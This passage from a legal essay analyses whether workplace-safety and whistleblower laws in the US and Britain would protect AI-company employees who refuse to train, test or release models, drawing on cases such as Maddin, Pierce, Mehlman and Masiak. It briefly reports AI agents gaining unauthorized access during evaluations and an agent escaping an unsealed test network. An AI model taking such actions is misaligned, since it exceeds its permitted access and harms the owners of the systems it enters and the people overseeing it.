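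Garrahan describes a similar case in which a man complained that a chemical gave him headaches, nausea and fainting. For several months he refused to work with it unless his employer ventilated the space and gave him proper protective equipment. The employer refused to ventilate, told him to train his replacement, and fired him when he refused. OSHA dismissed his complaint as an invalid refusal. Garrahan thought the case probably needed a fuller investigation, because it involved two refusals and many other protected acts. She apparently counted his refusal to train the replacement as the second, but didn't say whether the law protected it. Her answer would have been useful here, because refusing to prepare somebody else for a dangerous job is much closer to the evaluator's situation than refusing to do the job oneself.

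The technician's right to refuse would end when someone repaired the cabinet. She could not refuse the next day's work on the grounds that the experiment would lead to a dangerous product. She would also have to work for a private employer, because Section 11(c) does not cover federal staff outside the Postal Service. According to OSHA's desk aid, a scientist doing the same work for a federal agency would have to complain through her personnel office, OSHA's office for federal agencies or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles retaliation against federal employees.

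Other AI jobs involve more familiar physical dangers. An electrician in a data center might have to work on live equipment. A robotics engineer might have to stand within reach of a machine while an untested model controls it. The robotics case is unusual because the model's own behavior could injure the worker. If the engineer had asked for a barrier and her manager had refused, she would have a good claim without having to show that AI is dangerous in general.

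### Reviewers of violent and abusive material

The OSHA conditions may not cover psychological injury. Companies train filters on examples of the material they want to block, so people have to read or watch it and label it. Much of it is violent or sexually abusive, and reviewers who look at it for months can develop post-traumatic stress disorder. It is unclear whether the conditions would let a reviewer refuse to open the next batch.

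OSHA's definitions can be read to exclude or include psychological injury. Its page on imminent danger defines serious physical harm as damage to a part of the body so severe that the person can't use it, or can't use it very well, which seems to exclude psychological injury. But for "toxic substances or other health hazards," the same page includes exposure that substantially reduces "physical or mental efficiency," and the *Field Operations Manual* extends this to physical or mental health. A reviewer could argue that the material is a health hazard that reduces her mental efficiency, and that the harm needn't appear immediately.

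The argument has two weaknesses. OSHA wrote these definitions to help its staff decide when a danger is imminent, while the refusal regulation requires "serious injury or death" and doesn't mention mental efficiency. An employer would also say that the definition covers substances like solvents and lead, which can damage the brain, but not disturbing images.

Even if a court accepted that the injury counted, the harm usually builds up over many shifts, so the reviewer would have had weeks to call OSHA. The employer can also offer her shorter shifts, blurred images or other work. Her case would be strongest if the danger arose suddenly, for example if a doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder and warned her against further exposure, and the next morning her manager ordered her back to the same material without offering an alternative.

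A reviewer in that position should report the diagnosis whether or not she refuses the work. Garrahan describes a maintenance worker who refused to work in the dust of a sugar silo and learned the next day that he had an illness caused by inhaling dust. His employer suspended him for the refusal, then dismissed him after he handed over the diagnosis. Garrahan criticized the investigators for concentrating on his refusal and earlier complaints, because reporting a work-related illness is itself protected. Reviewers in California may also be better protected than others, since the state's rule does not require a threat of death or serious injury, but they would have to identify a safety violation.

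Many reviewers work for contractors. An employee of the AI company who complains about what the contractor's reviewers have to watch may also be protected. One example in OSHA's desk aid is a general contractor's safety manager who raises concerns about a subcontractor's employees. The AI company employee's protection would again depend on whether OSHA accepted that the material was a workplace health hazard.

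### Extending the rule by analogy

The best argument for applying the rule to the evaluator, and perhaps to the other two, relies on the Supreme Court's reasons for upholding it. Stewart observed that OSHA's inspectors can't be in every workplace around the clock, and that courts should read safety laws generously. The evaluator is the person best placed to check whether a test network is sealed, and he can do so before anything has gone wrong. Everyone else finds out later, sometimes much later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth case of unauthorized access, which had happened in January. The company missed it when it first searched its records and didn't find it until August. An outside agency, with far less access to those records, would be unlikely to have found it sooner.

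This argument assumes the employee suspects something beforehand. The published accounts of the 2026 cases mostly describe people finding out afterward. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the last day of the test and contained the incident within about an hour. Anthropic found its four cases by searching old transcripts. A right to refuse would have prevented these incidents only if someone had doubted the setup and been willing to refuse.

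The best reply is that the 1970 Act protects workers, not the public. Its stated purpose is safe conditions for "every working man and woman," and employers owe the general duty to provide a safe workplace to each of their employees. Stewart's reasoning depends on this, because he upheld the refusal right as a way for workers to get the protection the Act already guarantees them. The Act guarantees nothing to a company whose servers an AI agent breaks into, or to the victims of a pandemic, so refusing work to prevent those harms would not help anyone get a protection the Act provides.

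Stewart also stressed that the regulation only lets a worker step out of danger. An evaluator who refuses to run a test to protect strangers usually hopes the test won't happen at all. His manager can still assign it to someone else, but the evaluator's aim is closer to a shutdown, and in 1970 Congress declined to give OSHA's own officials the power to order one.

The reply is clearly the stronger reading of the Act, and *NFIB* has strengthened it further. Enforcement coming too late is a good reason for a legislature to write a different law, as Congress has done for truck drivers and seamen, who can legally refuse work because it endangers the public.

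The table compares the three cases with those of the laboratory technician and the content reviewer, assuming that each person is sincere and has already asked the employer to correct the problem.

| Worker | Own safety at risk | Real danger of death or serious injury | Too little time for an inspection | No safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | No | Doubtful: distant and hard to specify | No | Only if the company offers no other work |
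| Evaluator | No | Doubtful: could happen the same day, but probably not bodily harm | Doubtful: short notice, but no agency to inspect | Only if the company won't check the network or offer other work |
| Deployer | No more than anyone else | Doubtful: very serious, but disputed and dependent on a crime | No | Only if the company offers no other duties |
| Laboratory technician with a broken cabinet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no other cabinet or task is available |
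| Content reviewer | Yes | Doubtful: the injury is psychological | Usually no | Usually no |

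## Laws that protect refusals made for the public's safety

Congress has passed separate laws that protect truck drivers, seamen and railroad workers in some cases when they refuse work that endangers other people. A law for nuclear workers protects refusals only when the work is illegal. None of these laws covers people who train, evaluate or deploy AI models, but a law for AI staff would have to settle the same questions, such as whose safety counts and how imminent the harm must be. British law, by contrast, protects employees in any industry, including AI, who act to protect "other persons" from danger.

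### Truck drivers

The trucking law, the Surface Transportation Assistance Act, forbids companies to fire or discipline an employee for refusing to operate a vehicle in two situations, each with its own test (OSHA, *Surface Transportation Assistance Act*).

In the first situation, operating the vehicle would break a federal safety, health or security rule for commercial vehicles. The driver doesn't have to show that anyone would get hurt. But the text covers an operation that "violates" a rule, so a driver who makes a reasonable mistake about the rule may have no protection.

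The second situation requires no violation, but the driver must have a "reasonable apprehension" that a hazardous safety or security condition of the vehicle could seriously injure him or members of the public. The fear counts as reasonable only if a reasonable person in the driver's position would conclude that there is a real danger of an accident, an injury or serious harm to health. The driver must also have asked the employer to correct the condition, without success. According to OSHA's summary of refusal rights, this requirement applies to the first situation too, although the statute puts it in a paragraph about the second.

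The second test is much easier to meet than the one OSHA applies to other workers. The danger need not be imminent or life-threatening. The driver can qualify even if he had time to call an inspector or the company had other work for him.

The law covers mechanics, freight handlers and anyone else whose work directly affects the safety of commercial vehicles, but the only refusal it protects is a refusal "to operate a vehicle." A mechanic who won't certify a truck's brakes would have to argue that certifying a truck counts as operating it.

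### The driver who left his trailer

Three federal appeals judges disagreed about how broadly to read the word "operate" in the case of Alphonse Maddin, a driver for TransAm Trucking. *Testimony of Guerino J. Calemine, III* (Calemine, 2017) gives the fullest account of the facts. Calemine, a union's top lawyer, was urging the Senate to reject the Supreme Court nomination of Neil Gorsuch, the judge who had voted against Maddin. Calemine's opinions are partisan, but he took the facts from the Labor Department's record.

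On a subzero night in January 2009, Maddin was hauling frozen meat through Illinois. At about 11 p.m., with his fuel gauge below empty, he pulled over because he couldn't find the filling station that TransAm required him to use. According to Calemine, the company had given him the wrong directions. When Maddin tried to leave, the trailer's brakes had frozen. He reported the problem at 11:17, and TransAm promised to send a repair truck. He then found that the heater in his cab didn't work.

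Maddin fell asleep. His cousin phoned at 1:18 a.m. and later recalled that Maddin's speech was slurred and he sounded confused. Maddin's torso was numb and he couldn't feel his feet. He called the company again, and the dispatcher told him to "hang in there." About half an hour later he unhitched the trailer and phoned his supervisor, Larry Cluck, who told him either to drag the trailer with its brakes locked or to stay with it. Maddin drove off without the trailer. The repair truck arrived less than fifteen minutes later, and he came back to meet it. TransAm fired him within a week for abandoning his load.

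OSHA dismissed his complaint. Under section 11(c) he could have asked only for an internal review, but the trucking law entitled him to a hearing before an administrative law judge, a Labor Department official who takes evidence and rules on the case. The judge ruled for Maddin in 2012, and the department's review board agreed. TransAm appealed to the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which ruled against the company two to one in *TransAm Trucking, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2016).

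TransAm argued that Maddin hadn't refused to operate his truck, since he had driven it away. The board had interpreted "operate" to include any use of a vehicle under the employee's control. On that view, a driver who uses the truck more safely than his employer ordered has refused to operate it as ordered. The majority gave the example of a driver who is told to haul an overweight trailer, unloads part of the cargo first and then finishes the trip. Because Congress hadn't defined the word, the two judges deferred to the department. They added that a dictionary definition of "operate," to "control the functioning of," would have led them to the same result without deference.

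Gorsuch thought the statute plainly protected only a driver who refused to operate his truck. TransAm had let Maddin sit and wait for help, which in Gorsuch's view was the option the law required. He wrote that statutes are compromises, and that Congress may have found it easier to agree on "a right to sit still" than on rules for when a driver may use a truck in a way his employer forbids.

Calemine's best reply is the example of a driver whose company orders him to exceed the speed limit and who drives at the limit instead. He hasn't stopped driving, so on Gorsuch's reading the company could apparently fire him for disobeying an illegal order. The dissent doesn't address that kind of case. But the majority's position is less secure than in 2016, because *Loper Bright* has since ended the deference the majority relied on, and Gorsuch now sits on the Supreme Court.

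The disagreement would matter to AI staff, who may prefer to use a safer method than refuse outright. An evaluator who disconnects the test machines from the network before running the test has done roughly what Maddin did. The majority would treat that as a refusal to run the test as ordered. Under Gorsuch's approach, the company could fire the evaluator for running it his own way.

### Railroad inspectors

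The railroad law protects employees who refuse to break, or help break, a federal railroad safety or security rule. It also protects two kinds of refusal even when no rule is being broken. A worker may refuse to work when confronted by a hazardous condition related to his duties. And a worker responsible for inspecting or repairing safety-related equipment, track or structures may refuse to authorize their use if she believes they are hazardous. According to the history printed with the text on govinfo, the federal government's document site, Congress first protected railroad workers' refusals in 1980, the year of the *Whirlpool* decision, and rewrote the section in 2007.

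The protection for refusing to authorize equipment is the closest parallel in these laws to the situation of the deployer, or of an evaluator who has to certify a test environment. An inspector who won't clear a cracked rail is usually in no danger herself, and she may be at home when the next train crosses it. The statute doesn't specify whose death or injury counts, but this protection would be almost useless if it covered only danger to the inspector.

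Both kinds of refusal must meet conditions much like OSHA's. The worker must act in good faith, have no reasonable alternative and, where possible, notify the employer. A reasonable person would also have to conclude that the danger of death or serious injury is imminent and that there isn't enough time to remove it without the refusal.

Unlike OSHA's, the railroad law's time condition does not mention ordinary enforcement. This would help AI staff, because it wouldn't matter that no agency has power over the danger. To meet the condition, an inspector only has to show that the danger would arrive before anyone could remove it by other means.

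Congress made an exception for security staff who protect passengers and freight. They may report a hazardous condition, but this part of the law doesn't protect them if they refuse to work because of it. A similar exception for AI companies could exclude the people who guard model weights against theft, and they may be the first to notice that the safeguards are poor.

### Seamen and nuclear workers

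OSHA's *Seaman's Protection Act* has the widest wording. A seaman may refuse any duty the employer orders if he reasonably expects it to result in serious injury to himself, other seamen or the public. Unlike a truck driver, who has to point to a defect in the truck, he doesn't need to point to a defect in the ship, but he must have asked the employer to correct the unsafe condition. A reasonable person would have to agree that the danger is real, but it doesn't have to be imminent.

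The nuclear law is the narrowest. According to the text in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act*, a worker may refuse to take part in a practice that the nuclear statutes make unlawful if he has told the employer about the alleged illegality. The nuclear regulator's rule, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), also covers practices that break requirements imposed under those statutes. This matters because the government regulates nuclear plants in great detail, so a serious danger will often break some requirement. A similar law for AI would protect much less while there are few AI safety requirements to break, and it would not protect the three employees, whose companies break no law.

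| Law | What the worker may refuse | Violation required | Whose danger counts | Imminent danger required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking, first test | Operating a vehicle against a federal rule | Yes | No danger required | No |
| Trucking, second test | Operating a hazardous vehicle | No | Employee or public | No |
| Railroad, rule-breaking | Breaking a federal rail safety or security rule, or helping to | Yes | No danger required | No |
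| Railroad, hazards | Working in a hazardous condition, or authorizing hazardous equipment | No | Not specified | Yes |
| Seamen | Any ordered duty | No | Seaman, other seamen or public | No |
| Nuclear | An unlawful practice | Yes | No danger required | No |

### Proving retaliation

These laws are also easier to enforce than section 11(c), which gives workers 30 days to complain and lets only the government sue. Truck, railroad and nuclear workers have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and seamen use the trucking procedure.

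Under that procedure, the department is supposed to investigate within 60 days. If it finds that the complaint has merit, it issues a preliminary order, and the company has to take the worker back even while contesting the order. Either side can ask for a hearing. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 210 days of the complaint, a worker who hasn't delayed the case in bad faith can take it to a federal court, where either side can ask for a jury. The railroad law has the same 210-day rule, and nuclear workers have to wait a year.

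The most important difference is what the worker has to prove. Claims under section 11(c) have to pass the but-for test, while under the trucking, railroad and nuclear laws the worker has to show only that the act was a "contributing factor," meaning one of the things that led to the punishment. The employer can still win, but only by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker anyway. That standard is harder to meet than the usual civil standard of more likely than not.

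Suppose a company fires an evaluator who refused a test and also missed several deadlines. Under the but-for test, he loses if the company would probably have fired him for the deadlines alone. Under the contributing-factor test, he wins unless the company clearly proves that it would have fired him anyway.

Maddin's case shows how the test treats employers' most common excuse, that they fired the worker for something else. TransAm said it fired him for abandoning the trailer, but the review board found this explanation "inextricably intertwined" with his refusals to drag the trailer or stay with it, so the company's reason helped prove his claim. TransAm also accused him of leaving the trailer without hazard lights or warning devices, but the Tenth Circuit disregarded this because the company had never claimed to have fired him for it.

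A worker who wins can be reinstated and receive back pay with interest, compensation for other losses and lawyers' fees. The trucking and railroad laws also allow punitive damages of up to $250,000. Maddin's back pay covered the whole period from his dismissal to his reinstatement, and the court rejected TransAm's argument that it shouldn't have to pay for the Labor Department's delays. In a more recent case, OSHA found that TrueStart Transport had wrongly fired a worker for refusing to drive an oversized load unsafely. The department ordered the company to reinstate the worker and pay $46,094 in back wages and damages (US Department of Labor, *Department of Labor orders Maryland trucking company to pay $46K*).

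The trucking and railroad rights can't be waived by contract, so a worker couldn't sign them away in an exit agreement like the one OpenAI pressed on Kokotajlo. The procedure can still be very slow. Maddin waited more than three and a half years for the first ruling in his favor and about seven and a half years for the appeals court's.

### Stop-work authority on offshore rigs

Even when the law protects a worker who refuses a task, the manager can give the task to somebody else. The rule for offshore oil and gas operations, 30 CFR 250.1930, addresses this with stop-work authority. It requires each operator's safety program to give all personnel the authority, "without fear of reprisal," to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent risk or danger. The version in the eCFR dates from April 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

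The rule covers death and serious physical harm, as well as significant harm to land, air, mineral deposits or the "marine, coastal, or human environment," so a worker can stop a job that risks an oil spill even if nobody is likely to be injured. The rule also defines imminent danger without mentioning time, as any workplace condition, activity or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause" one of these harms.

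When someone stops the work, the person in charge must make sure it stops in an orderly way, and everyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the danger doesn't exist or has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing. Operators must also train new personnel in the procedure and review it at safety meetings.

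If the evaluator had this authority, his manager couldn't hand the test to a colleague that afternoon. Somebody with overall responsibility would first have to decide that the network was safe and record that decision. That person would still work for the company and could restart the test within the hour, but would find it hard to deny responsibility if the agent then escaped.

The rule tells operators what their safety programs must contain, but its weakness is that it gives no remedy to workers punished for stopping a job. It doesn't provide for a complaint to the Labor Department, back pay or a lawsuit, so these workers have to find another law to rely on. An AI company could give its employees stop-work authority now, but unless it also made an enforceable promise not to retaliate, at-will employees would have to trust it not to punish them for using that authority.

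### Protecting "other persons" in Britain

Section 100 of Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for taking, or proposing to take, "appropriate steps to protect himself or other persons" from danger that the employee reasonably believes is serious and imminent. An employment tribunal, the court that hears these claims, judges whether the steps were appropriate in light of all the circumstances, including what the employee knew and what advice was available. The employer has a defense if the steps were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed the employee for taking them.

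A related provision, section 44, protects people from punishments short of dismissal. Its protections in cases of serious and imminent danger used to cover only employees, but an amending order, *Protection from Detriment in Health and Safety Cases* (2021), extended them to "workers," a wider group in British law that includes many casual staff.

A case involving a chef named Masiak settled who counts as "other persons" under section 100. Masiak had worked for City Restaurants for just over a month. Thompsons' *Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey*, a law firm's note on a related case, reports that he refused to cook partially defrosted chicken because he thought it could harm customers, and that he left the premises. He had not worked there long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, but section 100 has no minimum period of employment. The employer argued that "other persons" meant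 only fellow employees. Personnel Today's *Health and safety at work legislation extends beyond the obvious dangers* reports that the Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected this argument in 1999 and held that the section covered dismissal for refusing to cook food that the chef considered a hazard to the public.

*Masiak* is the closest case under these laws to a refusal over a dangerous product. The chef was in no danger, and customers would have been harmed only after the restaurant served them undercooked chicken. But that harm would have come within days and wouldn't have depended on anyone using the product to commit a crime.

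A later case about another chef helps employees whose managers disagree with them about a danger. In 2008, Khaled Oudahar refused three times to mop behind the fryers at a London health club because, he said, maintenance work had left wires hanging from the wall. The maintenance manager told the company that the area was safe, and the company dismissed Oudahar, partly for disobeying instructions. The tribunal rejected his claim because the employer had looked into his account and genuinely disbelieved it. Employment Cases Update's *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd* reproduces the appeal judgment, which sent the case back. The appeal tribunal held that the tribunal should first have decided whether Oudahar reasonably believed in the danger and took appropriate steps. If he did, and the company dismissed him for taking them, the dismissal was unfair even though the company saw no danger. The judges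 reasoned that an employer could otherwise defeat the protection just by disagreeing.

### The three cases under these laws

The evaluator has the strongest case. If the trucking law applied to AI models instead of vehicles, running an agent would clearly count as operating one, and an unsealed network would count as a hazardous security condition. He would have to ask for a network check before refusing the test, as he would probably do anyway. His company could then move him to another project, but it couldn't cut his pay or fire him for refusing. However, his case still lacks a danger of serious injury, which the trucking law requires, as do OSHA's rule and the railroad law.

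The British wording favors him a little more. "Danger" doesn't have to mean death or serious injury, the threat could materialize the same day, and declining to start until a colleague has checked the network is a very modest step. A tribunal might still decide that the theft of a company's data isn't a danger to "persons." The British law is also the only one of the three that could apply without rewriting, since it already protects an evaluator employed in London.

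The deployer's job fits the railroad law almost exactly, because she inspects a system and has to authorize its use, as a track inspector does. Under the trucking law, her company would say that approving a model isn't operating it. She could argue that the release is the last chance to prevent the harm, especially if the company plans to publish the weights. That would help her show that there is no time to remove the danger without refusing. But the railroad law separately requires the danger to be imminent, and a criminal could take months to make a pathogen.

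Her colleagues' disagreement would weaken her case under both American laws, which share OSHA's test of what a reasonable person "would conclude." In Britain she needs only a reasonable belief, and two people can reasonably reach different beliefs on the same evidence. Under *Oudahar*, her managers' confidence in the model doesn't decide the matter. Because *Masiak* shows that danger to customers and other outsiders counts, she might well reach the question of imminence there too. The seamen's wording would suit her better than any of these, because it covers any ordered duty and doesn't require imminent danger. She would still have to show that approving the model "would result in serious injury," even though the injury would depend on a stranger committing a crime.

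The trainer has her best chance under the trucking wording, where the harm can be some way off and a "security condition" could include weights that a thief could copy. Her employer would reply that starting a training run is more like building a truck than driving one, and that a theft injures nobody until someone misuses the model. She would probably lose under the railroad and British wording because her danger isn't imminent. Section 100 separately protects employees who tell their employer about something connected with their work that they reasonably believe could harm health or safety, even if the danger isn't imminent. This protection applies where there is no safety representative or committee, or where the employee can't reasonably raise the matter through them. In London it might protect the trainer's warning about the safeguards, but not her refusal to launch the run.

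## State laws on refusing dangerous but lawful practices

The trucking, railroad, seamen's and nuclear laws each cover one industry, so an AI employee in the United States has to look to state law for a right that might already apply to her. New Jersey and New York both protect private employees in any industry who refuse to take part in certain practices that endanger the public, sometimes even when the practice is legal. New Jersey's rule began with the case of a medical researcher who objected to a drug her company was developing, which is the closest precedent for an AI researcher's refusal.

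### Grace Pierce and the saccharin formula

In 1975 Grace Pierce, a physician, directed a section of the medical research department at Ortho Pharmaceutical. She had signed a secrecy agreement but no fixed-term contract, so she was an at-will employee. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980) sets out the facts in the light most favorable to her, because the case never went to trial.

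Pierce was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid to treat diarrhea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. A similar formula was already sold in Europe, but the team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. In March everyone on the team except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently because the marketing division had told them to.

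Ortho's next step was to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce objected in a memo to the team. In May she told her supervisor that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would have stayed the same, but she believed Ortho was demoting her. She resigned in June and sued.

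The court used her case to change the law. Several states already had a public-policy exception to at-will employment, which lets a worker sue over a dismissal that offends an important public policy. California's courts had applied it to a man who refused to give false answers to a legislative committee, and to another who refused to help fix retail prices. Workers who objected to dangerous but lawful practices had been less successful. A Pennsylvania salesman lost his case after telling managers that he thought a new steel product was dangerous, and a Colorado nurse lost hers after refusing to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for the patients.

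Under the New Jersey version, an employer may not dismiss an employee for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy." To have a claim, the employee must identify a specific policy, which can come from legislation, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics. A code that serves only the profession's own interests doesn't count, and a regulation on a technical matter probably doesn't either.

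### Why Pierce lost

Six of the seven justices then ruled against Pierce without a trial. They relied heavily on her testimony that the safety of saccharin was medically debatable and that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. Her lawyer also conceded that the jury would hear no expert evidence that the formula was dangerous. The court concluded that she had objected to a controversial drug rather than a harmful one, and that no public policy forbids research on controversial drugs.

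The majority also relied on the FDA's review. Ortho had not yet applied to test loperamide, and once it did, the FDA would have had thirty days to block the tests. The majority therefore reasoned that Pierce could not have harmed anyone by continuing her work. It said the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on testing the drug anyway.

Pierce had cited only the Hippocratic oath, which tells doctors to do no harm but doesn't specifically prohibit research that involves no patients. The majority warned that "chaos would result" if any one doctor could decide, as a matter of conscience, whether a project continued. It added that employees may refuse work they think unethical, but that the employer may then dismiss them.

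Justice Pashman, the only dissenter, agreed with the new rule but thought the court had applied it badly, and he would have let a jury hear Pierce's case. He quoted the Declaration of Helsinki, the Nuremberg Code and the American Medical Association's guidelines on clinical research, all of which restrict human experiments that carry unjustified risks. Pierce's complaint had referred to "ethical standards" in general, and she could hardly have tailored it to a test that didn't exist when she filed it.

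Pashman also rejected the majority's fear of chaos. Pierce wanted to keep her job without working on the project. She claimed no power to stop the drug, and Ortho had carried on by giving the work to other people. He did not trust the FDA to catch the problem, since nobody knew whether Ortho would tell the agency that a safer formula was three months away. He also thought it self-defeating to make a professional wait until the harm was close. Under that rule, he wrote, Pierce might have had to wait until the first infant was in front of her, ready for a dose with 44 times the saccharin concentration allowed in soda.

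Pashman had the stronger argument about chaos, because one refusal had not held up the drug. The majority's stronger point is that a court needs some standard other than the employee's own judgment. Pashman answered that the medical codes supplied one, but AI researchers have no comparable body of detailed codes that governments and professional associations have endorsed over decades.

### New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act

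In 1986 New Jersey expanded on *Pierce* by passing the Conscientious Employee Protection Act (CEPA). One clause protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that she reasonably believes is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on public health, safety, welfare or the environment. Because the clause covers both objecting and refusing, cases about employees who only objected also help show what an employee who refused would have to prove.

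In a CEPA claim, the judge first decides whether there is a clear mandate of public policy closely enough connected to the practice. If there is, a jury decides whether the employee believed that the practice conflicted with that mandate, and whether that belief was reasonable. The employee doesn't have to prove an actual violation, and the clause doesn't include OSHA's requirements of personal danger, urgency and a lack of other work.

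Most of the difficulty is in the first stage. The New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998) shows how an employee can pass it when no law forbids what the company is doing.

In September 1989, Myron Mehlman, Mobil's chief toxicologist, gave a talk in Tokyo to managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary about the health hazards of gasoline. One of his slides put the benzene content of regular gasoline in Japan at 2.5 to 3.5 percent. Benzene can cause leukemia. According to Mehlman, a manager told him that the subsidiary's own figure was 5.7 or 5.8 percent and that reducing it would cost several hundred million dollars. Mehlman told them to reduce it or stop selling the gasoline.

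Mobil put Mehlman on indefinite special assignment the day after he got home, and dismissed him in November for using company resources to help his wife's publishing business. At trial, the manager denied having given him the benzene figure. The jury believed Mehlman and awarded him $3.44 million in compensatory damages and $3.5 million in punitive damages.

Japan had no law at the time that expressly banned gasoline with that much benzene, but the Japanese Petroleum Association, the oil companies' trade body, had a voluntary guideline that set a limit of 5 percent. Mobil's lawyer told the trial judge that no member would violate it. The Supreme Court held that the guideline, along with the other evidence, was enough to establish a clear mandate. The companies treated the limit as binding, and it reflected a scientific consensus that Mobil had not disputed. The court also cited government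 rules that addressed benzene less directly, such as a Japanese limit for drinking water and an American requirement to label products with 5 percent benzene as poison. Two justices dissented, partly because they were not satisfied that a clear mandate existed in 1989.

Mobil raised two further objections that an AI company might also raise. It argued that the policy had to protect people in New Jersey, but the court held that harm to people in other states or countries also counts. It also argued that Mehlman needed to have a specific policy in mind when he objected. The court disagreed, saying that the act's purpose was not "to make lawyers out of conscientious employees." An AI engineer could therefore refuse before identifying the relevant standard, although she would eventually need to identify one.

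### When a professional code is not enough

James Hitesman, a nurse who supervised the evening shift at a New Jersey nursing home run by Bridgeway, did not find one. In January 2008 he noticed that many patients and several staff had respiratory and stomach symptoms. He emailed the managers, then reported the illnesses to township, county and state officials under a false name. He thought none of them had responded adequately, so he gave a television station records with some of the identifying details removed. Bridgeway fired him for contacting the media and disclosing its records.

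A jury found Bridgeway liable but awarded no damages. A majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court held in *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014) that the claim should never have reached the jury. At trial, Hitesman had relied on the American Nurses Association's code of ethics and on Bridgeway's employee handbook and statement of residents' rights. The code required him to act when he saw incompetent or unethical care, but it set no standard for how a nursing home must control infection. The handbook and the statement didn't define acceptable care either.

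The court required Hitesman to cite an authority that governs the employer's conduct and distinguishes what is acceptable from what isn't with "a high degree of public certitude." He might have done better with federal and state guidance on infection control. The trial judge had mentioned some of this guidance before the trial, but the majority refused to consider it because it was not presented to the jury as evidence. One justice dissented, arguing that the evidence was sufficient and that Hitesman reasonably believed Bridgeway was breaking infection rules.

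A code telling software engineers to avoid harm would probably fail for the same reason as the nurses' code. A company's own AI safety policy is harder to classify. It may be much more specific than Bridgeway's handbook, for example by naming an ability that a model must not have at release, but a court might still treat a breach as an internal matter because the policy belongs to only one company. The trainer or the deployer would have a better claim if several companies had adopted the same threshold and treated it as binding, as the oil companies did with benzene.

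New Jersey courts have not protected refusals based only on the worker's own convictions. In its *Mehlman* opinion, the New Jersey Supreme Court described a nurse who lost her case after refusing, on moral, medical and philosophical grounds, to give dialysis to a terminally ill patient. A blood-bank supervisor who destroyed samples, allegedly to protest against unsafe identification practices, also lost, because the hospital had dismissed him for destroying them. The same reasoning would apply to an AI engineer who deleted a model to prevent its release. Different rules apply under statutes that protect belief itself.

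### Employees whose job is safety

The deployer and the evaluator would face the extra objection that they were only doing their jobs. A company could argue that a whistleblower law shouldn't protect a safety lead for calling a product unsafe, because judging safety is her job. If that argument succeeded, the people who know most about the danger would have the least protection.

The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously settled the point for CEPA in *Joel S. Lippman, M.D. v. Ethicon, Inc. and Johnson & Johnson, Inc* (2015). Ethicon makes medical devices, and the National Law Review's *Whistleblow While You Work* reports that Lippman's job included judging whether its products were too dangerous to distribute and whether to recall them. Ethicon dismissed him in 2006, saying he had had a sexual relationship with a subordinate. He said the company was retaliating against him for objecting to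 unsafe products.

The court held that the act protects "watchdog" employees like Lippman. Swartz Legal's summary, *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds That Protections of State Whistleblower Statute Apply*, quotes the court's view that the act "applies equally to all employees." The court did not decide why Ethicon had dismissed Lippman. An employee who routinely raises objections as part of the job may still find it hard to prove which one led to the dismissal.

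### New York Labor Law 740

New York's whistleblower law used to require most employees to show that the employer had actually broken a law and that the violation endangered the public. An amendment that took effect in January 2022 widened the law. The current rule is section 740 of the state's Labor Law, *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022).

Paragraph 2(a) protects an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about a practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." Paragraph 2(c) protects an employee who objects to, or refuses to take part in, "any such activity, policy or practice." The word "such" refers to the practices in 2(a), so an employee can be protected for refusing to take part in a dangerous practice even if it is lawful.

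A New York employee therefore doesn't have to identify a code, guideline or regulation that condemns the practice, the requirement that defeated Pierce and Hitesman. Like CEPA, section 740 omits OSHA's requirements of personal danger and urgency. Employees normally have to tell a supervisor and give the employer a chance to correct the problem before going to a public body, but the statute doesn't require this before a refusal.

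Section 740 protects an employee "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties," so it covers safety staff, as *Lippman* does in New Jersey. It also covers former employees and individual contractors, which could matter to freelance testers whom AI companies hire to look for dangerous abilities in their models.

An employee has two years to sue, compared with 30 days to file a complaint with OSHA, and either side can request a jury trial. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay, lawyers' fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the violation was willful, malicious or wanton. The employer has a defense if it acted for a reason other than the employee's protected conduct. A court can also make an employee pay the employer's legal costs if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

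The "substantial and specific danger" standard is older than the amendment, and courts had already held that mere speculation about harm doesn't meet it. In *Lawlor v. Wymbs, Inc* (2023), the New York Appellate Division applied it to the early COVID-19 pandemic. Sean Lawlor complained in June 2020 that his employer was letting a non-employee into the workplace without a mask or social distancing, and he said he lost his job for it. The court let his claim proceed, finding it "hardly 'mere speculation'" that people gathering indoors without masks, before vaccines existed, would expose employees, their families and other contacts to a deadly virus.

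At that stage, a known danger and a practice that made it more likely to spread were enough for the court, which did not ask whether this particular visitor was infected. It also took into account people who would never enter the building, whereas in *NFIB* the US Supreme Court treated the same virus as too general a risk for OSHA to regulate as a workplace hazard.

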